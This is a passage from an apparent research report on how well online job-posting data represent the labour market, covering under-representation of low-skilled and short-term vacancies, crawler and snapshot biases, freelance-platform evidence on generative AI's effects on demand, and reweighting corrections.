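In June 2013, Burning Glass had 1.6 million new postings across all jobs. Carnevale and colleagues assumed that new postings made up about 60 per cent of all those online during the month, which gave a total of 2.7 million. The official survey, JOLTS, counted 3.9 million openings, so the online total was about 70 per cent of the official count. They describe this ratio as an upper estimate compared with earlier months.

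The estimates by education are much rougher, and Carnevale and colleagues call them "back-of-the-envelope". JOLTS does not record education, so they used the education of the whole US workforce as a guide. About half of the postings stated no education requirement, and the researchers filled most of these gaps with the education of people already working in the same occupation and state. If 60 per cent of an occupation's postings stated no requirement, nearly half of its education figures would come from the workforce rather than from employers. Both sides of the comparison therefore relied at least partly on workforce data.

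Estimated coverage is lowest for the middle education group, not the lowest one. Part of the reason may be how employers write advertisements. An employer may give a high-school diploma as the minimum but list skills that suggest it prefers further training. The database would record this as a high-school job, which makes coverage look too high for high-school jobs and too low for the middle group. It is therefore safer to conclude only that coverage was much better for graduate jobs than for the rest.

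Comparing postings with the workforce probably also understates the gap, because low-skilled jobs tend to have higher turnover. When Carnevale and colleagues compared postings with official data on new hires instead, graduate jobs appeared even more over-represented.

They thought the main cause was unequal internet access among job seekers, and expected many of the problems to fade as access became universal. Internet access has since spread widely, but newer data still have gaps, so employers' choice of recruitment method is probably a more important cause.

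### Newer evidence from Europe and the United States

Napierala and colleagues compared job postings in the European Union with official surveys for the last quarter of 2020. In every country they compared except Estonia, high-skilled occupations had a larger share in the postings than in the survey, while middle-skilled and low-skilled occupations had a smaller share. These differences exceeded the survey's margin of error.

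The results by sector were less consistent. In most countries, professional services, finance and administrative support had too many postings and public administration had too few. Accommodation and food services, which employ many low-skilled workers, were mostly represented accurately, possibly because pandemic restrictions had closed many restaurants and hotels. A sector can also have the right number of postings but the wrong mix of jobs. If a hotel advertises for managers online but finds cleaners through personal contacts, its postings will under-represent cleaning jobs.

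Napierala and colleagues also checked which occupations were missing altogether. On average, 95 per cent of the occupations in the European classification had appeared in at least one posting since data collection began. The share was below 90 per cent only in Estonia and Greece. Small countries tended to have more missing occupations, probably because some jobs hardly exist there. Landlocked Hungary, for example, has no vacancies for deep-sea fishers. Napierala and colleagues conclude that missing occupations have more to do with the size of the labour market than with employers' reluctance to advertise online.

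This is good evidence that employers use the web for almost every kind of job, but not that they use it equally often for each. A single advertisement for a cleaner is enough for the occupation to count as present, even if employers fill thousands of other cleaning jobs by word of mouth.

Farming and fishing are the main exception. On average, 69 per cent of skilled agricultural and fishery occupations had ever appeared, and only 43 per cent in Greek-language postings. The group contains 14 occupations, so 8 were missing from the Greek postings. Some of these vacancies may be online but outside the database, which covers only websites hosted in the EU. Recruitment agencies looking for farm workers abroad may advertise on sites in countries such as Morocco or Ukraine.

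LMI on the Web summarises Marissa Hashizume's comparison of 11.5 million US postings that expired in 2025 with workers' job changes that year. The postings came from the National Labor Exchange (NLx) and the job changes from a household survey. Construction and extraction occupations made up 6 per cent of job changes but 2 per cent of postings. Healthcare practitioners and technicians made up 5 per cent of job changes but 14 per cent of postings. Per job change, NLx therefore had roughly eight times as many postings for healthcare practitioners and technicians as for construction and extraction workers.

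LMI on the Web describes it as encouraging that most of the 22 occupational groups differed by less than two percentage points, though a difference of two points can be a large error for a small group. If an occupation accounts for 3 per cent of job changes and 1 per cent of postings, the data under-represent it by two-thirds.

An older comparison by Burning Glass found similar gaps. Compared with employment, its postings from June 2017 to June 2018 contained too many jobs in management, computing and healthcare, and somewhat too few in food preparation, construction, production, personal care and office support. The correlation between postings and employment across occupations was about 62 per cent. The company had an interest in presenting its data as representative, so the gaps it reports are more credible. It calls the shortfall in low-skilled occupations slight, but a comparison with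 hires instead of employment would probably show a larger shortfall.

### Why studies disagree about construction

Carnevale and colleagues, Burning Glass and Hashizume all found that construction jobs were under-represented in US postings. But Indeed Hiring Lab, using data from 2018 to 2022, found construction over-represented on Indeed in all eight countries it examined. In Germany, Peede and Stops found construction slightly over-represented on the public employment agency's portal in 2015.

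Part of Indeed's result probably comes from how it classified jobs. Official vacancy surveys record the employer's sector, while Indeed sorts postings by job title, so Hiring Lab had to assign job titles to sectors. It describes this as easier for construction, transport and retail than for jobs such as "manager". But if a hospital advertises for an electrician, a method based on job titles may count the vacancy under construction, while the official survey counts it under healthcare. Many such cases would make construction look over-represented in Indeed's data and healthcare under-represented.

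Hiring Lab found that construction was over-represented in every country and transport and retail in most, while healthcare tended to be under-represented. It acknowledges that imperfect matching of jobs to sectors could explain some of the differences.

The mix of jobs in a dataset also depends on where its postings come from. Many construction firms are small, and a small builder can advertise directly on Indeed, whereas NLx is better at covering large employers. Large hospitals often advertise on their own websites, and Burning Glass gives this as the reason healthcare is well represented in its data. A job board that received fewer of those advertisements would have a smaller share of healthcare jobs and a larger share of other jobs, including construction.

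The benchmarks also differ, since Hashizume compared postings with job changes and Indeed Hiring Lab compared them with official vacancies. Many construction workers find their next job through a subcontractor or a union hiring hall, which may send them to a site the next morning. A job filled this quickly counts as a job change but rarely as an open vacancy in a survey, so construction can have too few postings by Hashizume's measure but not by Indeed's. This doesn't fully explain the different findings, because Carnevale and colleagues also compared postings with official vacancies and found too few postings in construction.

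Classification is less likely to explain the German result, because Peede and Stops could link the advertisements to official records of the establishments that placed them. Construction employers in Germany seem to use the public portal. But "construction" includes electricians and labourers, and Australian employers use job boards less for construction labourers than for construction trades. A database could therefore contain the right share of construction jobs and still include too few labourers' jobs.

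### The German portal and the choice of benchmark

The German portal is the strongest counter-example to the claim that postings under-represent low-skilled work. Peede and Stops compared its vacancies with Germany's official employer survey, which, unlike JOLTS, records the skill level of each job. The two matched very closely in 2015. By 2019 the portal had slightly too few skilled jobs (those that require vocational training) and slightly too many complex ones.

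Several features of the German data help explain the match. Employers can advertise on the portal for free, which matters most for jobs they could easily fill in other ways. Peede and Stops weighted each advertisement by its number of vacancies, so one advertisement for ten cleaners counts ten times, whereas most commercial databases would count it once. They also removed temporary work agencies from both the survey and the portal data.

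Public portals may also attract a disproportionate share of low-skilled vacancies. Carnevale and colleagues observed that US public job banks tended to be skewed towards low-wage, low-skilled jobs, although few employers used these job banks. A public portal and a commercial database from the same country could therefore have opposite biases.

But the portal matches the survey only in its mix of jobs. Peede and Stops estimate that their sample covers about 40 to 50 per cent of all vacancies in Germany. If the portal had 45 per cent of the vacancies at every skill level, it would match the survey's mix perfectly while missing more than half of all vacancies. Such a gap would not distort the share of low-skilled jobs, which matters most for calculating an AI posting share.

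The official survey may also miss some of the low-skilled jobs that the portal misses, such as a cook's job that a restaurant gives to the cook's cousin the same afternoon.

A hypothetical town with 500 kitchen workers and 500 accountants illustrates how much this can matter. In a year, employers there hire 300 kitchen workers, because turnover is high, and 100 accountants. They advertise 80 of the kitchen jobs and 95 of the accounting jobs. Each advertised job has its own posting and stays open for 30 days. Employers fill the rest by word of mouth within a day.

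| Measure | Kitchen workers | Accountants | Kitchen workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People employed | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Hires in a year | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Vacancies open on an average day | 7.2 | 7.8 | 48% |
| Postings online on an average day | 6.6 | 7.8 | 46% |

The postings cover only 27 per cent of the kitchen jobs that employers filled during the year, against 95 per cent of the accounting jobs. This gap is visible only in the comparison with hires, because the postings look almost perfectly representative when compared with employment or open vacancies.

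Researchers should use open vacancies to study which jobs employers are struggling to fill, and hires to study what work people are starting. The German portal seems to be a good source for the first purpose. The evidence that low-skilled jobs are under-represented is stronger when postings are compared with hires. That evidence comes from the new-hire data that Carnevale and colleagues used, from the European comparison by occupation and, for construction, from Hashizume.

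Indeed Hiring Lab is again more positive. It found that its postings generally matched new hires closely by occupation, covered all major occupations, and advertised pay fairly close to what new hires earned. Postings clearly fell short only at the top of the pay scale, in Ireland, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

This suggests that Indeed does not miss low-paid work in general. But the pay comparison includes only postings that state a wage, and Hiring Lab notes that employers may be less likely to do so for higher-paid jobs. Low-paid jobs could therefore be over-represented among postings with a wage even if they are under-represented among all postings. Hiring Lab also found that accommodation and food services were under-represented in all eight countries. It suggests that employers in this sector may hire informally or advertise several vacancies in one posting.

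### Whether coverage has widened

Canada has one of the clearest records of how online recruitment has grown, because employers report in an official survey how they are trying to fill their vacancies. According to Statistics Canada's *Job vacancies, third quarter 2019* (2019), employers used online job boards for 75.6 per cent of vacancies, up from about 66 per cent four years earlier. Indeed Hiring Lab's yearly figures from the same survey are 67 per cent for 2015, 76 per cent for 2019 and 79 per cent for 2024, so most of the growth came before the pandemic.

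Canadian employers kept using older recruitment methods as they moved online. In 2019 they used personal contacts, referrals and informal networks for 65.6 per cent of vacancies. They must have combined these with job boards in many cases, since the percentages for the two methods add up to well over 100. An employer may therefore advertise a job online, which puts it in the posting data, and still give it to a friend of an employee.

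Low-skilled and middle-skilled jobs were probably among those that moved online, although these totals do not show which jobs did. Suppose that 40 per cent of Canadian vacancies were for highly qualified people, and that employers already used job boards for 85 per cent of these in 2015. A rise to 100 per cent would have added only 6 percentage points to the total. The total rose by 12 points between 2015 and 2024, so at least half of the increase would have come from other jobs.

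US data also suggest that coverage grew before 2020. Carnevale and colleagues estimated that Burning Glass's postings covered 60 to 70 per cent of official openings in 2013. Using the same method, Burning Glass estimated its coverage at 85 per cent for 2016. Over roughly the same period, the number of websites it searched grew from more than 15,000 to more than 45,000. The extra sites may have added little, however, because Carnevale and colleagues had found that 501 sources supplied 91 per cent of its postings.

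Indeed Hiring Lab reports that US postings on Indeed grew by 112 per cent between January 2015 and January 2020, while official job openings grew by 35 per cent. Indeed therefore had about 57 per cent more postings per official opening than five years earlier (2.12 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 1.57). Some of the extra postings may have come from employers that switched from other job boards, which would not widen the coverage of a database that already collected from those boards. Postings and openings have moved together since the start of the pandemic, and Hiring Lab interprets this as a sign that the shift to online recruitment has levelled off in the United States.

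The share of Australian employers using job boards rose from 46 per cent in 2016 to 58 per cent in 2025. This figure is lower than Canada's partly because it is a share of employers rather than of vacancies, which the Canadian survey counts.

Low-skilled jobs are still under-represented, even though online postings now cover more of the job market. Australian surveys from 2023 to 2025 show low use of job boards to recruit labourers and sales workers, and US data from 2025 show a shortfall in construction postings. For Europe, *Enhancing taxonomy-based extraction* reports that far more employers recruited online after the pandemic but that low-skilled jobs remained under-represented. Its evidence for this under-representation seems to come from the comparison by Napierala and colleagues, which used data from 2020, so it does not show how large the European gap is now.

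Employers can also recruit online in ways that job-posting data miss. The share of Australian employers that recruited through social media rose from 6 per cent in 2016 to 19 per cent in 2025. In Canada, employers used social media for 32.4 per cent of vacancies in 2015 and 51.9 per cent in 2019. Databases can include advertisements on public pages of sites such as LinkedIn, but a web crawler will probably never collect a café owner's post for kitchen help in a private group for local residents.

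## Why short-term vacancies are under-represented

Job-posting data can under-represent short-term vacancies in two ways. An employer may fill a short-term vacancy without posting it, or may post it so briefly that the database misses it or gives it little weight. The second problem also affects permanent jobs, but it probably affects short-term jobs more, because an employer who needs someone for Saturday has no reason to keep advertising after that day.

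### Jobs that employers never post

Recruiting takes much the same effort however long the job lasts. If an employer spends four hours writing an advertisement and reading applications, that is about 0.2 per cent of the hours worked in a full-time job lasting a year, but a quarter of the hours worked in a two-day job. Employers therefore have good reason to fill very short jobs through former staff, agencies or the informal channels they also use for low-skilled work.

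The best-known evidence on hiring without vacancies covers jobs of all lengths. In *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring*, Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2013) analysed 577,268 monthly reports that US establishments sent to JOLTS from 2001 to 2006. Workshift cites this paper, whose exact figure for the share of hires made at establishments with no vacancy at the end of the previous month is 41.6 per cent.

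To estimate how quickly vacancies open and fill, Davis and colleagues built a model of daily hiring. In the model, a fixed share of open vacancies fills each day and a fixed number of new ones opens. They calculated which daily rates would produce the hires and month-end vacancies that employers had reported. The average vacancy lasted 20 working days overall, but 8.3 in construction, 14.6 in leisure and hospitality, and 35.4 in health and education. Many vacancies must therefore have opened and filled between two month-end counts.

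An earlier version of the paper, *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (2009), estimated that more than one in six hires involved no vacancy as JOLTS defines it. That is well below the 41.6 per cent of hires made at establishments without a recorded vacancy, so many of those hires probably did involve one. Some of the one in six may also reflect the JOLTS definition, which excludes jobs for which an employer recalls laid-off staff and positions that a temporary agency or outside contractor will fill. For example, a factory that asks an agency for a packer would not report a vacancy.

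### Postings that disappear too quickly

A snapshot of the postings open on one day under-represents short-lived ones, because the stock of open postings equals the flow of new postings times their average duration. Suppose that 100 one-week postings and 100 eight-week postings appear every week. The one-week postings make up half of the flow, but on any given day 100 of them are online alongside 800 eight-week postings, so they make up only a ninth of a snapshot. A count of every posting live at some point in a four-week month falls in between. It includes the postings already online at the start and those that appeared during the month, so one-week postings make up 500 of the 1,700 counted, or 29 per cent.

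These shares apply only when the number of new postings and their duration are both constant. If employers doubled their one-week postings, the snapshot would show the full increase within a week, compared with eight weeks if they doubled their eight-week postings.

A database of new postings avoids this distortion only if its crawler finds them all. Suppose the crawler visits a site every *k* days and a posting is online for *d* days. If *d* is at least as large as *k*, the crawler is certain to find the posting. If *d* is smaller:

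chance of finding the posting = d ÷ k

A weekly crawl has a 3 ÷ 7, or about 43 per cent, chance of finding a posting that stays up for three days. If the crawler runs late on Sundays, it finds three-day postings that went up from Friday to Sunday but misses those from Monday to Thursday, which have already been taken down. The calculation assumes that employers post evenly through the week. If restaurants advertise weekend shifts every Wednesday and take the advertisements down on Friday, a Sunday crawler will find none of them.

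The table shows what happens if employers post 100 three-day and 100 eight-week advertisements every week.

| What the researcher counts | Three-day postings | Eight-week postings | Three-day share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new postings in a week | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| New postings that a weekly crawl finds | 43 | 100 | 30% |
| Postings online on one day | 43 | 800 | 5% |

The share of postings that crawlers miss depends on the site. Lightcast's crawlers visit busy sites most often, so they probably miss few postings on large job boards and more on small local sites. A vacancy advertised in several places is also easier to find. If a crawler visits two sites once a week on unrelated days, the chance of finding a three-day posting that appears on both rises to 67 per cent. But Napierala and colleagues point out that some sites block crawlers.

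Removing duplicates can also drop short-term vacancies from the data. Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, and Eurostat, its statistical office, jointly collect online job advertisements from across the EU. According to their *Delivering evidence from online job advertisements* (2025), the system treats an advertisement as a duplicate if another has the same description and location. Lightcast merges matching advertisements within a 60-day window. If a bar posts the same advertisement every week for eight weeks to find extra weekend staff, either system could count eight short-term vacancies as one.

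Davis and colleagues' figures show how much the difference between stock and flow can matter for real vacancies. They sorted establishments that had hired or lost anyone during the month by staff turnover into five groups with equal employment. Vacancies lasted 8.7 working days on average in the group with the highest turnover and 87.9 in the group with the lowest. Their estimates imply that the highest-turnover group opened about 62 per cent of the five groups' new vacancies but had only about 30 per cent of the groups' open vacancies at the end of the month. Establishments that rely on short-term staff must have high turnover, although high turnover can also come from permanent staff resigning or from rapid growth.

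### Which datasets are snapshots

Official vacancy statistics are mostly snapshots, while commercial databases usually offer flows.

| Data | What they count | Type |
|---|---|---|
| JOLTS vacancies | Vacancies open on the last business day of the month | Snapshot |
| EU vacancy surveys | One day in the quarter, a three-month average or all vacancies in the quarter, depending on the country | Mixed |
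| Lightcast, "newly posted" | Postings that appeared during the month | Flow |
| Lightcast, "active" | Postings live at any time in the month | In between |
| National Labor Exchange | Postings that closed during the month | Flow |
| Cedefop and Eurostat advertisements | Every advertisement found, with its first and last active dates | Flow |

EU countries count vacancies differently, as Napierala and colleagues describe, which makes their figures harder to compare. A country that counts vacancies on one day will appear to have fewer short-lived vacancies than one that counts them throughout the quarter, even if employers in both recruit in the same way.

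A dataset with start and end dates is the most flexible, because researchers can calculate either a stock or a flow from it. Cedefop has used about 134 million advertisements of this kind from 2021 to 2024, but the dates are least precise for the shortest postings. An advertisement that a weekly crawler finds on only one visit may have been online for anything from a few hours to almost two weeks. *Study on inferring job vacancies from online job advertisements* (Suffian, 2024) summarises an attempt to estimate vacancies from Cedefop's advertisements. The results were promising for some countries and industries, but the data could not yet be used to estimate the total number of vacancies.

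### Short-term jobs that researchers remove

Some short-term vacancies are in the original data but not in the published analysis. Peede and Stops used the vacancies that were on the German public portal on 15 October of each year from 2015 to 2019, so *k* in the crawling formula is 365. If an establishment advertises one AI job a year for 30 days, on a random date, the advertisement has about an 8 per cent chance of being in that year's sample. For a five-day advertisement, the chance is just over 1 per cent. This may be one reason so few German establishments in the study had an AI posting.

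A snapshot taken on the same autumn date every year also misses some seasonal work, such as strawberry harvest jobs that a farm advertises in March. If AI jobs take longer to fill than other jobs, the AI share of postings will be higher in a snapshot than among new postings.

Peede and Stops also excluded temporary work agencies, which accounted for about 30 per cent of the vacancies in their source, because agency workers usually work for a client. If an agency advertised a six-month data engineering job at a logistics company, for example, the data would attribute the advertisement to the agency, although the AI project is at the logistics company. This would be a serious error in a study that links AI postings to each establishment's employment records.

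The logistics company's project is therefore missing from the study, unless the company also advertises for AI skills itself. Agency work is a major source of short-term jobs, so excluding it means the results reveal little about those jobs. Peede and Stops also left out traineeships and self-employment, which removes freelance projects.

Excluding the agencies also changed the trend. According to a 2023 presentation by Peede and Stops, the agencies' share of vacancies fell from 35 per cent in 2015 to 21 per cent in 2016. The total number of vacancies rose by 4 per cent, while the number without agencies rose by 26 per cent. A researcher who saw only the second series would think German employers had sharply increased their recruitment.

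In the same presentation, Peede and Stops repeated their analysis with the agencies included, and the estimated effect of AI on total employment remained close to zero. This is reassuring about their main result, but the agencies' clients are still missing because the advertisements count towards the agencies that placed them.

### Little direct evidence by type of contract

There is little direct evidence on how well job postings cover short-term contracts. The main comparisons with official data examine occupations, sectors, regions, education or pay, but not contract length. The argument that short-term jobs are under-represented therefore relies mostly on stock-and-flow arithmetic and on indirect evidence such as staff turnover.

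Short-term vacancies are hard to count partly because postings seldom contain reliable information about contracts. Cedefop and Eurostat extract the type of contract from advertisements but still class it as experimental. They use this label for information they do not yet consider fit to publish, for example because too few advertisements include it or because they have not tested it enough. Lightcast records jobs as permanent by default, so a comparison based on its data would undercount short-term jobs even if the database contained them all.

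Official surveys leave out some short-term work too. According to *Jak wnioskować o zapotrzebowaniu na kwalifikacje na podstawie ogłoszeń*, a Polish presentation on inferring skill demand from advertisements, Poland's labour demand survey does not cover civil-law contracts, which employers can use instead of ordinary employment contracts, although its labour force survey does. If job postings and the labour demand survey miss the same jobs, they can match well and still misrepresent the work on offer.

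Household surveys do cover short-term work but miss some of the shortest jobs. Hobijn (2012), in *The Industry-Occupation Mix of U.S. Job Openings and Hires*, explains that the monthly US survey counts a new hire only if the person still has the job at the end of the month. He corrects for this with a formula:

actual hires = hires in the survey × λ ÷ (1 − e^(−λ))

Here λ is the monthly rate at which people leave their jobs. If jobs last a year on average, λ is 1/12 and the survey's figure for hires has to rise by only 4 per cent. If they last a month, λ is 1 and the figure has to rise by 58 per cent. If they last a week, actual hires would be more than four times the survey's figure. Hobijn assumes that new workers leave at the same rate as everyone else, but notes that people are more likely to leave early on, so the true correction is probably larger.

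The same problem affects the European comparison by Napierala and colleagues, who counted people who had started their current job within the previous three months. This count would miss a two-week job that someone had started and finished in that time. Their benchmark may therefore understate how many short-term vacancies are missing from the postings.

### Advertisements that stay up too long

Some errors work in the opposite direction. Napierala and colleagues mention employers that keep advertisements online when they are not trying to fill a job. A staffing agency might advertise for warehouse workers all year so that it always has candidates. In a series of snapshots, this advertisement counts as much as 52 one-week advertisements posted one after another. The data overstate demand for warehouse workers if the agency hires nobody, but understate it if the agency hires 200 people through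 the advertisement.

Lightcast's 120-day limit on active postings reduces the problem by removing many advertisements that no longer lead to jobs, but it also removes some that employers are still using to hire.

Advertisements that rarely lead to a hire may have become more common. Indeed Hiring Lab compared two periods in which US employers hired at the same rate, 3.5 per cent of employment a month. Vacancies were 3 per cent of all jobs, filled and unfilled, in early 2014 and 4.4 per cent in the three months to April 2025, so hires per vacancy had fallen by roughly a third.

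Hiring Lab suggests that cheaper online advertising may have encouraged some employers to keep looking for a perfect candidate. It links this to complaints about "ghost postings", which stay online for a long time but whose applicants seldom get a reply. Employers may also have opened more genuine vacancies than there were people to fill them. The figures come from JOLTS rather than from postings, so they do not show how many advertisements are for jobs that do not exist.

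Seasonal jobs cause timing errors. A ski resort's early advertisements for winter jobs appear months before the official vacancies and are counted in several monthly snapshots. Advertisements can also appear later than vacancies. Napierala and colleagues observe that employers tend to wait until January to advertise a vacancy that arises at the end of the year. Their comparison used the last quarter of 2020, so both errors could have affected it. Comparing data over a whole year would remove much of the mismatch, but a count of open postings would still give the resort's advertisements too much weight.

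### Short-term demand on freelance platforms

Online freelance platforms are the one large market where researchers can observe demand for short-term work in detail. On sites such as Upwork, a client describes a project and freelancers bid for it. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes Upwork as a spot market for short-term projects that are usually remote. Clients can change what they buy within weeks, faster than firms can change employment contracts, so the effects of AI should appear early on these platforms. But nearly all the work is digital, so researchers can learn little from it about short-term jobs in kitchens, fields or warehouses.

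Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) collected almost 1.4 million postings from one global platform between July 2021 and July 2023 for *Who Is AI Replacing?*. They grouped the postings by the skills that clients often requested together, then compared the change in "automation-prone" work, such as writing and coding, with the change in "manual-intensive" work, which included data entry, audio and video services. This difference-in-differences design assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT.

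In the eight months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, postings for automation-prone work fell by 21 per cent relative to manual-intensive work. The relative fall was 30 per cent for writing, 21 per cent for software, app and web development, and 10 per cent for engineering. After the release of image generators such as Midjourney, postings for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17 per cent relative to the same group. Postings also fell more for types of work that people more often searched for together with "ChatGPT" on Google, which supports the view that AI caused the decline.

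These estimates may be too small because the comparison group included data entry. Demirci and colleagues treated data entry as relatively safe from AI, but clients can use AI for much of it. If ChatGPT also reduced demand for data entry, the comparison understates the effect on writing and coding.

In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 3 million postings from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups of skills. They then used GPT-4o, a language model, to help label 12 groups as work that AI could replace, 59 as work that it could complement and 45 as unaffected. Postings for replaceable work fell by 25 per cent relative to the unaffected groups. The actual number of such postings fell by only 7 per cent, so most of the gap arose because demand for other work grew.

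Changes in demand for individual types of work varied widely around the averages. Relative to the trend in unaffected work, postings for writing "About Us" pages fell by 59 per cent and those for translating Western European languages by 23 per cent, while postings for machine learning rose by 24 per cent. Demand for AI-powered chatbots almost tripled. Demand for work that AI could complement did not change significantly overall, but clients posted fewer jobs for novices.

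The decline in replaceable work was concentrated in projects that clients expected to last one to three weeks. Snapshots of ordinary job postings give the least weight to advertisements that are online briefly, and official vacancy counts such as JOLTS exclude outside contractors. If firms first use AI to replace small jobs they would otherwise have contracted out, neither source is likely to show it.

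Postings on these platforms do not always lead to hires either; in the data of Demirci and colleagues, clients awarded as few as 25 per cent of the posted jobs. Two studies with data on completed work nevertheless support the main findings. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) used postings, bids and transactions from September 2021 to August 2023 and found a substantial loss of demand in the markets most affected by ChatGPT. *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (2023) found that the number of filled jobs fell in markets where AI mainly displaced freelancers and rose where it mainly made them more productive. Its data omit some postings for translation and web development because these markets exceeded the platform's limit on data retrieval.

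In the latest study, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), who work for OpenAI and Upwork, compared the kinds of work people used ChatGPT for with the kinds clients requested on Upwork. Between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2025, 43 of 63 categories fitted a simple pattern of substitution, in which categories that were relatively common in ChatGPT lost share on Upwork and the others gained it. Content-writing postings fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall.

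The other 20 categories did not fit this pattern. Most of them lost share on Upwork even though people seldom used ChatGPT for them, so something other than direct substitution must have affected them, such as new software or changes in what clients needed. Total Upwork postings also fell over the period, so a category could gain share and still have fewer postings than before.

Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, content writing fell by a further 0.57 percentage points to 1.27 per cent of Upwork postings, while video and animation rose by 1.38 points to almost 10 per cent. Web development's share fell by 1.98 points and mobile development's rose by 2.27, so the earlier decline in demand for coding did not continue in every kind of programming, at least as a share of postings.

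Chin and colleagues also examined postings that asked for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output. Fixed-price budgets for these projects were 52 per cent higher than for other projects in the same category and month, but hourly rates were only about 1.5 per cent higher. Among hourly contracts that led to paid work, freelancers on AI-related projects worked 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days, so the higher budgets probably reflect larger projects more than better hourly pay.

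This fits the earlier finding that demand fell most for the smallest jobs. But the comparison does not show that AI made projects larger, because clients with large projects may be more likely to ask for AI skills.

Even on these platforms, postings do not show all use of AI. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, reports that many freelancers use the same tools that clients could use instead of hiring them. If a client posts a job for a product description and the freelancer drafts it with a chatbot, the posting still appears in the data as an ordinary writing job.

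## What weighting and statistical models can correct

Researchers can correct job-posting data for some of the missing vacancies if they know roughly how many vacancies of each kind there should be. The simplest correction is reweighting, which means counting under-represented kinds of posting more heavily. Statisticians call it post-stratification when they do it after collecting the data. The researcher sorts the postings into cells, such as occupations, sectors or regions, and gives every posting in a cell the same weight:

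weight = the cell's share of the benchmark ÷ the cell's share of the postings

Suppose that 5 per cent of postings for high-skilled jobs list AI skills, compared with 0.2 per cent of those for low-skilled jobs. In a database of 10,000 postings, 70 per cent are for high-skilled jobs, but according to an official survey, only 45 per cent of vacancies are.

| | High-skilled | Low-skilled | All |
|---|---|---|---|
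| Postings | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| AI postings | 350 | 6 | 356 |
| Weight | 0.45 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.64 | 0.55 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 1.83 | |
| Weighted postings | 4,500 | 5,500 | 10,000 |
| Weighted AI postings | 225 | 11 | 236 |

Weighting lowers the AI share of postings from 3.56 to 2.36 per cent. The unweighted figure was about 50 per cent too high, even though the database had the correct AI share for each kind of job.

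Reweighting can also correct a misleading trend. If more employers start to advertise low-skilled jobs online and the mix of postings shifts to 60 to 40, the unweighted AI share drops to 3.08 per cent, even though employers' demand for AI skills hasn't changed. A researcher who recalculates the weights every year will still get 2.36 per cent.

Very large weights make the results erratic. Suppose cleaners account for 4 per cent of vacancies but only 10 of the 10,000 postings, so each of those 10 has a weight of 40. If a keyword search wrongly counts one of them as an AI posting because the employer uses a chatbot to screen applicants, that mistake adds 0.4 percentage points to the overall AI share. Researchers can cap the weights or merge cleaners with a larger group, but cleaners will still be underrepresented.

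### Weighting by employment and by vacancies

*Burning Glass Technologies’ data use in policy-relevant analysis* (Cammeraat and Squicciarini, 2021) proposed occupation weights for postings from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It compared postings from 2010 to 2019 with official employment figures and found the postings especially useful for high-skilled occupations. Because the benchmark is employment, occupations with high staff turnover will still have too small a share of the weighted postings.

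Employment is a more natural benchmark for estimating how many people already have AI skills. *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries* (Green and Lamby, 2023) uses it to estimate the share of workers with the skills to develop AI systems. The paper multiplies the share of AI postings in each occupation by that occupation's share of employment and adds up the results. In 2019 these workers made up about 0.3 per cent of employment in the average OECD country, ranging from 0.2 per cent in Greece to 0.5 per cent in the United Kingdom.

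Green and Lamby doubted that the postings from some countries were representative, so they applied the AI posting shares of US occupations to every country. Their estimates for Greece and the United Kingdom therefore differ only because the two countries have different mixes of occupations. The Greek estimate would be the same even if Greek software firms asked for AI skills half as often as American ones. Green and Lamby regard their figures as an upper bound because AI posting shares are high in the United States.

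They also had to assume that people working in an occupation have the same skills employers ask for in new recruits. Green and Lamby acknowledge that nobody has verified this. They cite Hershbein and Kahn's finding that the education requirements in postings match the education of existing workers fairly well, but this may not hold for AI skills, which are newer. A bank with 100 statisticians might ask for machine learning in all five of its new advertisements while most of its current staff have never used it.

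The AI workforce in these estimates more than tripled between 2012 and 2019, almost entirely because the share of AI postings rose within occupations. Weighting doesn't check this part of the result, because it changes only how much each occupation counts.

Arthur Turrell and colleagues instead weighted British advertisements to match official vacancy statistics by industry. This avoids the turnover problem, but industry weights can't correct the mix of jobs within an industry. If hotels seldom advertise for cleaners, doubling the weight of every hotel posting will add few cleaning jobs.

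Calibration lets researchers match several benchmarks at once. Suppose one survey finds that 55 per cent of vacancies are low-skilled and another that 20 per cent are in rural areas, but neither reports how many are both. The researcher looks for weights that match both figures and change the original data as little as possible. One way is to adjust the weights to fit the first figure, then the second, and repeat until they fit both.

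In Poland, Maciej Beręsewicz and colleagues combined online advertisements with the official labour demand survey, which counts vacancies but does not record the skills they require. They took the skills from the advertisements, which they weighted by calibration to match the survey's totals. Without weights, the advertisements overstated demand for interpersonal and managerial skills and understated demand for technical and physical ones, mainly because they included too few jobs for craft workers and machine operators.

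### When posted and unposted jobs differ

All these weights depend on the assumption that, within a cell, the jobs employers post are like the jobs they don't post. Statisticians call such data "missing at random". The name is confusing because the chance of being missing can differ greatly between cells. It only has to be unrelated, within each cell, to what the researcher wants to measure.

The assumption can fail for cleaning jobs, for example. Suppose there are 1,000 vacancies for cleaners. Hospitals advertise 100 of them online, and two of those postings ask for experience with AI-guided cleaning robots. Small offices fill the other 900 by word of mouth, and none of those jobs involves AI. The true AI share is 0.2 per cent, but the share among the postings is 2 per cent. If a researcher gives each posting a weight of ten to make up for the missing vacancies, the AI share for cleaners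 will still be 2 per cent, and the error will count ten times as much in the overall result.

Unadvertised high-skilled jobs can affect the accuracy of a national AI share more than unadvertised low-skilled ones. In the first example, the weighted share was 2.36 per cent. If no low-skilled vacancy required AI skills, the correct figure would be 2.25 per cent. But if the AI share of all high-skilled vacancies, including the unadvertised ones, were 4 per cent instead of 5, the correct figure would be 1.91 per cent. Claims about low-skilled work itself, however, depend on the low-skilled cell.

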